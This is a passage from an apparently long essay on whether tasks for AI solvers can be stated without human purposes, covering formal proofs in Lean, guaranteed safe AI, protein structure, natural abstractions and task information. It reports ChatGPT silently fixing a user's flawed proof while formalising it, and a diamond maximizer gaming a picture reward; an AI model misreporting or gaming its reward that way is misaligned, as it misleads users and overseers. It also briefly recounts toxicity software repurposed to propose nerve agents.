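The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the terms in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). From his definitions, the theorem needs only the following:

1. A field, which is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In this one, 1 + 1 must not equal 0.
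2. The permanent of an n × n table of variables.
3. A circuit, which is a finite list of steps. Each step is a variable, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier steps, and the circuit's size is the number of steps.
4. The claim that for every whole number k there is some n, at least 2, for which no circuit of size nᵏ or less computes the permanent.

Nothing on this list refers to people or to why anyone would want the theorem, and a prover can work without knowing why. Mathematicians wanted it mainly as an easier relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. After the two proofs appeared, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

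The fourth item does reflect a human interest, because complexity theorists use "at most nᵏ steps" as a rough stand-in for "practical to compute". But the definition has little to do with practice. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a constant. If c were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, this bound would exceed n³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows. Someone who read only the theorem might wrongly think it was motivated by a need to process large tables.

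OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The two bounds satisfy the fourth item equally well. Most mathematicians would prefer the stronger result, but the task as stated does not include that preference.

### Checking that the statement is the right one

Someone also had to choose this theorem. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts a 1956 letter to John von Neumann in which Kurt Gödel wrote that a fast enough proof-finding machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. The machine would still need a source for those questions.

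According to 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic's Lean code runs to about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's to about 440,000. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to follow those lines to know that it works. But Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people meant.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is roughly the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement about all natural numbers, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem needs a, b and c to be positive. VP ≠ VNP has a similar problem. In a field where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and has small circuits. A formaliser who left out the condition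 that excludes such fields would have asked for a proof of something false.

People tend to notice mistakes like these, because no one can prove a false statement. Buzzard applies this point to the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in the other direction is harder to catch. If a theorem about even numbers accidentally requires them to be odd as well, it is true because there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a short and worthless proof.

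For some theorems, even reading the statement is a lot of work. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture. And the code doesn't always state the theorem a reader might expect. OpenAI released a large set of results, 290 of which came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

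An AI could make the comparison instead of a person. Naru News reports that two days after the release of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, only AI had compared the Lean text with the conjecture. But such an AI has to know what mathematicians mean by their words, so it couldn't be a solver that had learned nothing from them.

A formal task can also leave out what its user wanted. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a user who claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the user's proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The user asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof. ChatGPT corrected the error without saying so and returned a proof that Lean accepted. This proved the theorem, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know whether the original argument worked.

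The same gap appears in research mathematics. In OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, Bastounis and colleagues found an estimate that needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the Lean code. The mismatches they found concern intermediate results, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem itself. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions another OpenAI result whose Lean version gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper.

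Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, including extremely ambiguous ones, so a number theorist can still notice a missing "positive" in a single line. Mathematics therefore supports the view that human purposes can stay outside the task language itself, as long as someone who understands mathematicians checks what goes into it.

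### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose using formal statements and proofs for AI that acts in the world. Their programme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

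Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model would include rainfall, river flow and the movement of the gates. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance each year that the water rises above 40 metres. The verifier would have to show that, if the world model is right, the AI keeps within that limit.

This specification refers only to height, time and probability. Engineers may have chosen 40 metres because there is a town below the dam, but the specification doesn't mention the town. An AI could respect the limit by opening all the gates at once, drowning people fishing downstream. The engineers could add a limit on the flow, which is also physical, but only if they foresee the danger. Or they could write "nobody gets hurt", but then the world model must contain people. To estimate the risk, it would have to predict where they fish and whether they leave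 when they hear a siren, which requires a human model.

The specification can only use quantities that the world model represents, just as a PDDL user can't ask for the shortest route if the domain doesn't record distance. A guaranteed safe AI could therefore have a specification vocabulary with no terms for people, but its designers would have to translate every hazard into physics beforehand. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody could model threats such as pandemics accurately enough for a proof to mean much.

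The British government's research agency ARIA backed related work with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. By late 2026, AI can write formal proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long, so the verifier looks much more achievable than it did in 2024. But proving things about a large neural network is different from proving things about matrices, and none of the leading companies' general-purpose models comes with a guarantee of this kind. Better provers also can't correct bad rainfall figures or reveal that people fish downstream.

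### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Structure prediction means working out that shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in 2021, does this accurately for many proteins.

The success condition for predicting a protein's structure is almost entirely physical. In CASP, a long-running contest for programs that do this, the organisers compare each prediction with an experimental structure that the contestants haven't seen. They line up the two chains as well as possible, find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of the right position, and average the four percentages. If these are 70, 85, 95 and 100, the prediction scores 87.5. People chose the four distances, but they could explain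 the whole test without mentioning medicine.

People also chose which proteins to measure. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures. Human proteins are the most common there, and biologists have deposited thousands of structures from the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. Proteins in cell membranes are scarce because they are hard to crystallise. The archive therefore reflects human diseases and the limits of laboratory instruments, although its vocabulary of atoms and coordinates has no terms for either.

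A solver may not be able to use that information. Jumper and colleagues grouped similar proteins and sampled each member of a large group less often, so heavily studied proteins did not dominate the training. Even without that step, a machine that detected many structures from one virus would have no basis for connecting them with coughing. Protein structure is good evidence for the view because people's interests shaped the data without becoming part of the target.

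### Where "toxic" brings people back

Drug designers often begin with a task as physical as AlphaFold's. They look for a molecule that binds tightly to a given protein, and chemists can measure that binding in a test tube. But many molecules that bind well would kill the patient, so the designers also need one that isn't toxic.

A molecule's structure alone does not make it toxic. Theobromine, a chemical in chocolate, is far more dangerous to dogs than to people. Toxicity also depends on the dose and on who takes the drug. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in the children of women who took it while pregnant.

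Designers can replace part of the word's meaning with laboratory tests. The allergy drug terfenadine could disturb the heartbeat by blocking hERG, a channel in heart cells, and it left the American market in the late 1990s. Companies now routinely measure how strongly a new molecule blocks hERG. The result is a concentration, which a machine could use without any information about hearts. But people had to supply the reason for testing this channel, and they learned it from patients.

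A system can represent parts of the human body without having a human model, since a liver, for example, has no beliefs or preferences. But some side effects are psychological. European regulators suspended the weight-loss drug rimonabant in 2008 because it was linked to depression. A system that predicted such effects would need to represent something about moods, and one that predicted addiction would need to represent behaviour. Biology alone also doesn't determine how much toxicity is acceptable. Oncologists use cisplatin even though it can damage the kidneys, but that risk would be unacceptable in a treatment for hay fever.

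Leaving the purpose outside the language also lets people with terrible purposes use the same language. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had changed software that penalised predicted toxicity so that it rewarded toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. They kept the same vocabulary and changed only the direction of the search, which was where the medical purpose had been.

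### What the solvers learned from

The systems that proved VP ≠ VNP are language models, which learn from human writing. Such a model still has all its human categories available when its task contains none. So although these proofs show that a task language can do without human categories, a solver may still need them.

AlphaFold 2 is better evidence about solvers, since it learned from protein sequences and structures. So is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Both are extremely narrow. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Shah doubted that developers could teach general scientific reasoning this way when learning it from people is so much easier. The record up to 2026 supports his doubt,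 though partly because developers had little commercial reason to try anything else.

### Turning wants into tasks and results into benefits

Even a perfect solver of human-independent tasks might not be much use. Kumar and Garrabrant suppose that a machine has mastered theorem proving, or the manufacture of objects atom by atom, and ask how anyone would use it to bring about a better future. Somebody has to turn what people want into tasks the machine can accept, and then turn the results into things people want. Giving a few people, or even everyone, access to such a machine doesn't guarantee that this goes well. One of Drexler's earlier open questions was how to exploit a superintelligent theorem prover.

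One reply is that people can do both jobs themselves, as they often have. Valiant's conjecture was stated 47 years before a machine proved it, and mathematicians have many others. Biologists turned a wish to understand disease into a contest about distances between atoms, and other biologists now use the predicted structures to look for drugs. In these fields, specialists had spent decades finding questions that were both precise and worth answering.

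Keeping human purposes out of the specification language can take a lot of work. A city that wanted a new transit system from a machine using such a language would have to turn every concern about wheelchairs, noise and late-night safety into numbers, then check the design for anything it had missed. As machines get faster, writing specifications will take up a growing share of the total time, and chatbots can already do much of that writing. But chatbots model people, so they aren't the kind of translator that Kumar and Garrabrant asked for. Neither is Drexler's chat-and-sketch bot, which keeps human purposes out of the language the solver receives but does so by learning about the customer.

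## The view that some categories belong to the world and not only to us

Someone who wants a machine to make diamonds may not have to explain what a diamond is. A machine trained on data about minerals would probably already group diamonds together, because they have the same density and hardness and bend light in the same way, so each of these properties helps to predict the others. The person would only have to indicate which category they meant. Picking one category out of a million would take about 20 bits.

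The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls the general idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that very different learners will arrive at many of the same categories because of how the world is structured. If so, a task language can include words like "diamond" and "tree" without giving a machine much information about people, because the machine would have those categories anyway. Designers also wouldn't have to translate every such word into physics.

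### Grue, natural properties and lilies

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that evidence alone does not favour the categories people use. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. A learner that uses "green" will expect emeralds dug up in 2051 to be green, while one that uses "grue" will expect them to be blue.

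The definition of "grue" mentions a date, which makes the word look like a trick, but speakers of a language that had only "grue" and "bleen", the word for the opposite combination, would need a date to define "green". Goodman himself answered that people rely on "green" because they have used it in so many past predictions, which makes the preference a fact about human habits.

David Lewis thought the preference had a basis in the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that there is a property for every set of things, so the Moon and someone's left shoe share a property that nothing else has. Very few of these properties are natural. *Naturalness of Properties* explains that Lewis counted the fundamental properties of microphysics as perfectly natural and wanted to explain all the others in terms of them. An explanation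 of "tree" in terms of particles would be enormously long, so Lewis's scale of naturalness doesn't show why a learner would learn that category. Some philosophers reject the scale and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, think people project onto the world differences that come from their own "contingent concerns and purposes".

John Dupré took a position between these, which he called promiscuous realism. He argued that real similarities in nature support many classifications, and that people choose among them for their own purposes. Botanists used to put onions and garlic in the lily family, but that gave florists no reason to group them with lilies. An oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine, so "tree" is a poor category for tracing ancestry, but it is a good one for predicting where to find shade or timber.

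Dupré's argument counts against the view that the world determines a single list of categories, but Wentworth's hypothesis is weaker than that view. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides the hypothesis into several claims. One is that most learners use categories from the same fairly small stock, though each may use a different part of it. Another is that a general learner can acquire the rest when it needs them, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the category from a few snowfalls. A botanist and a florist could therefore use different categories and still learn each other's.

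The reason to expect a shared stock of categories is that most details of a thing make no difference at a distance. A mouse fleeing from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair. Wentworth makes this precise by looking for information that is available in many places at once. Any small patch of a gear is enough to work out how fast the gear is turning, but not how one atom on the other side is jiggling.

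### Two conditions on a variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem about two learners, Alice and Bob. Each has a model that assigns probabilities to what they might observe, and the two models may have nothing in common internally. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network.

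A latent variable is something in a model that the learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain observations, such as the die's bias. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X1 and X2, and call the latent variable L. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

```
Mediation:    P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)
Redundancy:   H(L | X1) = 0   and   H(L | X2) = 0
```

Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent once L is known, so L accounts for any connection between the two parts. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine L. In the redundancy condition, H(L | X1) is the average number of bits still needed to determine L after seeing X1.

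The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed box, with two well-separated samples of the gas as the parts. Redundancy very nearly holds because a cubic centimetre of air contains enough molecules for either sample to determine the temperature more precisely than any thermometer can measure. Mediation also very nearly holds, because collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion until the details of one sample don't help predict the details of the other. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, stresses that this applies to a human, an alien or a superintelligence. After a short time, any of them can predict the gas only from its energy, volume and number of molecules.

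### The translation theorem

In their theorem about translation, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and that each one's latent variable satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever model Bob turns out to have, if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which makes it a natural latent.

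Alice can compute her variable from X1 alone or from X2 alone, and the two results always match. Given the value of Bob's variable, X1 and X2 are independent by mediation, so Alice's two results are independent as well. Independent results can always match only if just one result is possible. Each value of Bob's variable therefore determines the value of Alice's.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X1 as his latent variable, because it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X1. Bob could equally use X2, so her variable has to be a function of X2 too.

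The assumption that Alice's variable mediates is essential, as a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* points out. Without it, she could choose a variable that always equals 0, which anyone can compute from anything but which explains nothing.

Alice and Bob only have to agree about these two parts of the world, and may disagree about everything else. But they can't count on there being anything useful to translate. An interesting natural latent exists only if the two parts obey some constraint, such as having the same temperature, and are otherwise independent. In practice the constraint is usually approximate. The theorem then guarantees that Bob's variable leaves no more than

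```
ε_med + 2 × ε_red   bits
```

of uncertainty about Alice's. Here ε_med measures how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation, and ε_red is the largest number of bits about Alice's variable that either part leaves open.

### A coin in two halves

Meeting one of the two conditions exactly can mean meeting the other only approximately. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and Alice splits 1,000 flips into two halves. Mediation holds exactly, since anyone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing about one half from the other. But each half gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of about 0.022, so the two estimates will differ by about 0.025 on average.

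Neither half determines the bias exactly, so Alice has to round it. If she rounds it to the nearest hundredth, the two halves will usually give different values. If she records only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7, they will almost always give the same range. But mediation then fails, because 340 heads in one half would still be a reason to expect about 340 in the other. The bias is only approximately a natural latent, and Alice can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

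Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler variable. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, for which either side could come up more often. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about Carol's majority, compared with 1 bit without any information.

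The majority itself is not a natural latent. It satisfies redundancy well, but we would expect very different results from the next batch after 510 heads than after 900, even though the majority is the same.

### Asking for diamonds

The problem in Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Diamond maximizer* (2015) shows what such a variable could do for a task language. The problem is to describe a program that would make as much diamond as possible with practically unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because the amount of it seems to have an exact definition, the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, so any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values.

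Another Arbital entry, *Ontology identification*, uses an imaginary case to explain a serious difficulty that remains. The programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In their machine's model, each atom is a basic symbol, carbon has the code number 6, and every atom has a list of the atoms bonded to it. They tell the machine to maximise the number of 6s whose lists contain exactly four 6s.

Then the machine gets data from experiments in nuclear physics. If its programmers allowed it only hypotheses in which everything is made of basic atoms, its best remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, made of basic atoms, is simulating nuclei and sending the results to the machine's webcam. The goal is defined only in terms of basic atoms, so the machine will try to increase the amount of diamond in the world that contains this computer, and it has no reason to make diamonds in the world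 its programmers live in.

If the machine adopts nuclear physics, its new model has no symbol 6 (carbon) for the goal to count. A person would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. Rewarding the machine for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, since it could hold photographs up to the webcam. The same problem could arise long before the machine discovered anything about nuclei, if it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

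A designer who had natural latents could define the goal differently. If a rough stone is cut in two, tests on either piece would show whether the stone is diamond, so redundancy holds. Given the material, the temperature and a few similar facts, the vibrations of the atoms in one piece don't help predict those in the other, so mediation approximately holds. The designer could then ask for more of the material that this variable identifies, instead of for a pattern of 6s. The theorem implies that any model that predicts the two pieces equally well and explains the connection between them must contain enough information to determine whether the stone is diamond. This applies to a model built from quarks, and even to the gigantic computer, which would have to represent the stone somewhere in its simulation.

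But the theorem doesn't settle which natural latent the designer meant. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. A diamond made of it would be slightly heavier, and tests on either half would reveal the difference, so a learner could have one category for all diamonds and another for diamonds of ordinary carbon. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have included that clause. *Ontology identification* compares the choice to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if people knew every fact about the animal's brain, they would still have to decide how much they care about a mind with some human abilities and not others.

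### How to cut up the world

All of this mathematics depends on dividing the observations into parts. Chan and colleagues object that an equally reasonable division can make the redundancy disappear. Suppose two particles on a line are 1 metre apart, and their midpoint is at either −10 or +10. The position of either particle is enough to tell which side the pair is on, so that information is redundant. A physicist could also describe the pair by its midpoint and by which particle is on the left. If these vary independently, knowing one gives no information about the other, and the redundancy disappears although nothing in the world has changed.

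Wentworth replies that the world has a preferred division, because physical influences pass between neighbouring regions of space. Each region should have its own variables, and no variable should mix distant regions. A physicist who commented on the critique uses the same rule to choose variables in quantum mechanics. Erik Jenner, one of the critics, was not convinced, since physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and the distances from it.

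Wentworth's reply seems good enough for the diamond. The two halves of a stone are obvious parts, and any machine that can handle objects must track them separately. It is harder to find suitable parts for a category like "three". Another commenter had a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor, and noticed that you can't tell from any one of them how many things are there. The same is true of a complete set of teaspoons, since you can't tell from a single spoon whether another is missing.

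A more general problem, similar to Goodman's, is that any one-to-one relabelling of a natural latent is also a natural latent. If both halves of an emerald reveal its colour and the date of the observation, they also reveal whether it is grue. The theorem guarantees that speakers of the two languages can translate each other's words, but it gives no reason to prefer either language. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about the gear. Its speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, and the mathematics they reviewed did not single out the quantities people use. Wentworth has since proposed looking for components of a summary that are natural over different pieces of a system, which would partly solve this problem. In an electronic circuit, this would separate the individual wires and transistors.

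### From the theorem to real learners

The theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation, and a real learner may not have one that does. It might memorise, or model only one of the two parts. Chan and colleagues note that no theorem shows that evolution or training will produce learners that use natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that they will. Any variable that mediates must contain at least the information in a natural latent, so, they argue, a system will tend to use the smallest such variable if it has to predict one part of the world from another and has little room to store or send information. Experiments have also tested whether different learners converge, and in 2023 Chan and colleagues found that evidence mixed.

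Even if the information is in the machine's model, people may be unable to extract it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but in practice nobody can read it. Similarly, a designer may know that the machine's model determines which stones are diamonds but have no practical way to find the variable that represents diamonds. *Ontology identification* suggests searching the model for things bonded to four similar things, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and asking the programmers when several candidates turn up. These methods all require a model whose structure people can inspect.

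Chan and colleagues also objected that the early theorems concerned infinite distances, at which even a gear's speed would be lost in noise. The error bounds in *Natural Latents* largely resolve this problem. In *The Plan*, however, Wentworth accepts that his mathematics covers what information a model needs much better than how the model represents it, and he calls the question of how neural networks represent the structure of their surroundings "wide open". *Natural abstractions*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on these problems full-time.

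### Whether "finished" is natural

A decorator paints the lower half of a wall blue. The job is finished if the client asked for a two-tone wall, but only half done if the client asked for a blue one. The wall is physically the same in both cases, so you can't tell by measuring it whether the job is finished. The same is true of "useful", since a ramp that is useful to someone in a wheelchair may be in everyone else's way.

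A commenter on *The Plan* objected that some categories depend on the kind of mind that uses them. "Love" and "humor" may be natural for people but less so for an AI. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that an AI could learn them by observing people, just as someone from the tropics could learn about snow. This seems right for "finished". An observer can tell whether the job is done from the wall and the client's instructions together, from the client's reaction, and perhaps from the payment. "Finished" could well be a natural latent over these.

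But a machine that learned the category this way would need data about clients and would end up with a model of what they want. A domain-restricted AI is supposed to lack both. A category can therefore be natural in Wentworth's sense and still contain a lot of information about people. Cars are a less extreme example. Chan and colleagues think "car" is probably as natural as "tree", and any learner with enough video of streets would probably form it. Its concept of a car would include the height of the seats and the width of the doors, which suit human bodies.

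The view is most useful for task languages when the evidence for a category lies in things that would be much the same without us. Materials, temperatures, chemical reactions and many kinds of organism are good candidates. Someone could ask for a tonne of diamond, or for a furnace that stays at 900 °C, in words that a very different learner could translate into its own model, though the amounts and limits would still come from people. The view is less useful for artefacts, and least useful for words like "finished", which a machine can apply only if someone tells it what the client wanted. One request can contain both kinds of word. A jeweller who orders a flawless diamond asks for a material that any mineralogist's machine could identify, and for a grade that depends on what a trained person can see at ten times magnification.

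## How much information a worthwhile task needs

A jeweller ordering a diamond can specify the grade in one word, "flawless", because the supplier already knows the much longer rules behind it, such as which marks count and at what magnification. The information in a task therefore includes what the listener already knows as well as the words of the order.

### A command is short only in some language

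The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to state it in a given language. Computer scientists usually pick a programming language, because then there is no doubt about what each description produces. The Kolmogorov complexity of x in a language L is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

```
K_L(x) = length of the shortest program p such that L(p) = x
```

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

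The number depends on the language, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B there is a constant c such that

```
| K_A(x) − K_B(x) | ≤ c     for every x
```

This is because we can put an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest program for x in B. The result is a program for x in A that is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped.

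A 10,000-bit interpreter hardly matters when describing a file of a billion bits, but it is 500 times as long as a 20-bit command. Theorists value the invariance theorem because it makes complexity nearly independent of the language, but it gives very little reassurance about task languages, where nearly everything people say is short.

Suppose the definition of "flawless" takes 2,000 bits in a language that lacks the word. If a designer gives the word an entry in a dictionary of 32,768 names, each order needs only 15 bits to specify the grade. Specifying it in a hundred orders takes 200,000 bits without the word and 3,500 with it, including 2,000 for the definition. The definition is now in the dictionary instead of in each order, so a supplier without the dictionary can't fill the order.

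No designer can give everything a short description. Only 1,023 strings are shorter than 10 bits (counting the empty one), so at most 1,023 things can have descriptions that short in any one language.

### Two famous problems in under 2,000 bits

Some worthwhile tasks can be stated briefly even to a listener with almost no background. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a machine that goes through these numbers in order, tries all the pairs of smaller primes, and halts if it finds a number that no pair adds up to. Asking whether that machine halts is the same as asking whether the conjecture is false.

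The machine in question is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a table of rules. For each combination of an internal state and a symbol on the tape, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A machine with n states has 2n rules. Each rule is a choice among 2 symbols, 2 directions and n + 1 next states, where the extra one means "halt". Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, count machines in this way, and taking the logarithm of their count gives the bits needed to pick one out:

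```
bits = 2n × log2( 4(n + 1) )
```

Programmers have competed to make these machines small. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* announced the first explicit ones, built by his student Adam Yedidia, in 2016. Later that month, Aaronson's *Three announcements* reported a much smaller machine for the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where a certain function equals zero. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) gives the sizes its authors knew of at the time. bbchallenge's *Cryptids*, a page kept by enthusiasts, lists the current records, both from Google DeepMind.

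| | Goldbach's conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| First machines, 2016 | 4,888 states, about 139,000 bits | 5,372 states, about 155,000 bits |
| Reported in 2021 | 27 states, about 370 bits | 744 states, about 17,200 bits |
| Records, October 2026 | 21 states, about 270 bits | 95 states, about 1,630 bits |

Even these figures are a little high, because renaming a machine's states doesn't change what it does. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson allows for this and puts the information in an n-state machine at roughly n log2 n bits plus a multiple of n. For the 21-state machine, ignoring the order of the 20 states after the first saves 61 bits, which leaves about 210, or as much as a computer typically uses to store 26 characters of English text.

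The machines start on a blank tape, so the input adds no information. Aaronson contrasts this with a universal machine, which can have very few states and still run any program, but only because someone has written the program on its tape in a suitable format. For the blank-tape machines, the listener needs only the rules for reading a Turing machine's table.

Mathematicians would rather have more background and shorter sentences. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics poses the Riemann hypothesis to Lean, the proof checker, in one line:

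```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` marks where a proof should go, and `RiemannHypothesis` is a name in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. If Mathlib had a million names, picking this one would take 20 bits. The rest of the information that specifies the task is in the library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there.

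A short statement can be very hard to act on. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean, so the 95-state machine never halts. The request did not have to include those lines. A short program could eventually print a proof too, by trying every possible text in order of length until Lean accepted one, though it would run for an absurdly long time. In Kolmogorov's sense, a proof adds almost no information to its statement and the rules for checking it, so what the solver adds is computation.

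Being short doesn't make a task worthwhile, however. A machine called Antihydra has only six states and can be described in about 58 bits. It tracks two numbers, which start at 0 and 4. If the second number is even, written 2b, it becomes 3b + 2 and the first goes up by 2. If it is odd, written 2b + 1, it becomes 3b + 3 and the first goes down by 1. So (0, 4) leads to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and then (5, 36). The machine halts if the first number is 0 when the second is odd, and nobody knows whether that ever happens.

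Enthusiasts found Antihydra while sorting through the six-state machines; nobody designed it to express a problem. There are about 2.3 × 10^17 such machines, so specifying one takes about 58 bits. Dos Santos and colleagues have since automated part of the sorting, and their system found exact rules of this kind for eleven more machines without a prior description of the problems. Someone who has the current list of 1,094 unresolved six-state machines needs only about 10 bits to pick one out. But neither the 58 bits nor the 10 include the reason anyone would care about Antihydra more than some other 58-bit string.

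### When many outcomes will do

A proof is either valid or not, but in most practical tasks, many outcomes would satisfy the user and many others wouldn't. In *Position*, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) propose a way to measure how much information the user has to convey.

They describe a task by a space of possible outputs and two sets of constraints: explicit ones, which the user states, and implicit ones, which the user intends but leaves unsaid. An output is acceptable if it meets both. Let Y be an output the user has in mind and Ŷ the output the machine produces. The task specificity, σ, is the smallest mutual information between Y and Ŷ that makes Ŷ acceptable with a probability above some chosen level. If all outputs are equally likely beforehand, σ is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs minus the logarithm of the number of acceptable ones.

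Suppose a robot has to clear ten things off a kitchen table, and each can go in the fridge, the dishwasher, the drawer or the bin. That makes 4^10, or 2^20, possible outcomes. The milk belongs in the fridge, a dirty plate in the dishwasher, a passport in the drawer and an apple core in the bin. The other six things are old corks, and the user doesn't care where they go, so 4^6, or 2^12, outcomes are acceptable. The task needs 20 − 12 = 8 bits of information, two for each of the four things that matter.

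The user says, "Milk in the fridge, plate in the dishwasher, and don't let the passport get wet or cold." The first two instructions supply 2 bits each. The third rules out the fridge and the dishwasher for the passport, which supplies 1 bit. A robot with only these 5 bits would have 2^15 outcomes left and would succeed one time in eight if it chose among them at random. The listener has to supply the other 3 bits by knowing that a passport doesn't go in the bin (1 bit) and an apple core does (2 bits).

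Those 3 bits are information about people, but they are the same in nearly every kitchen, so a manufacturer can build them in once. For a robot that has them, the specificity of the task is below 8 bits from the start. If some users feed apple cores to a rabbit, the manufacturer can't decide this in advance, and the robot has to ask the user or know something about them.

#### The cost of ordinary words

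Wagner and colleagues also compare the cost of describing a result in natural language with the cost of writing it out exactly in a formal one. Their lower bound for natural language is

```
L_NL ≥ σ + Δ
```

Here Δ, the "translation gap", is the number of extra bits needed to describe an output in a general language instead of a code built for the subject. If a subject has four equally likely outputs, a code built for it needs 2 bits per output. A general language also has to leave room for everything else, so it might assign each of the four a probability of only 1/64. It then needs 6 bits per output, and the gap is 4 bits.

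The formal route costs H(Y) + R. H(Y) is the information in a complete output, and R is whatever the notation wastes. Setting the two costs equal gives a threshold:

```
σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ
```

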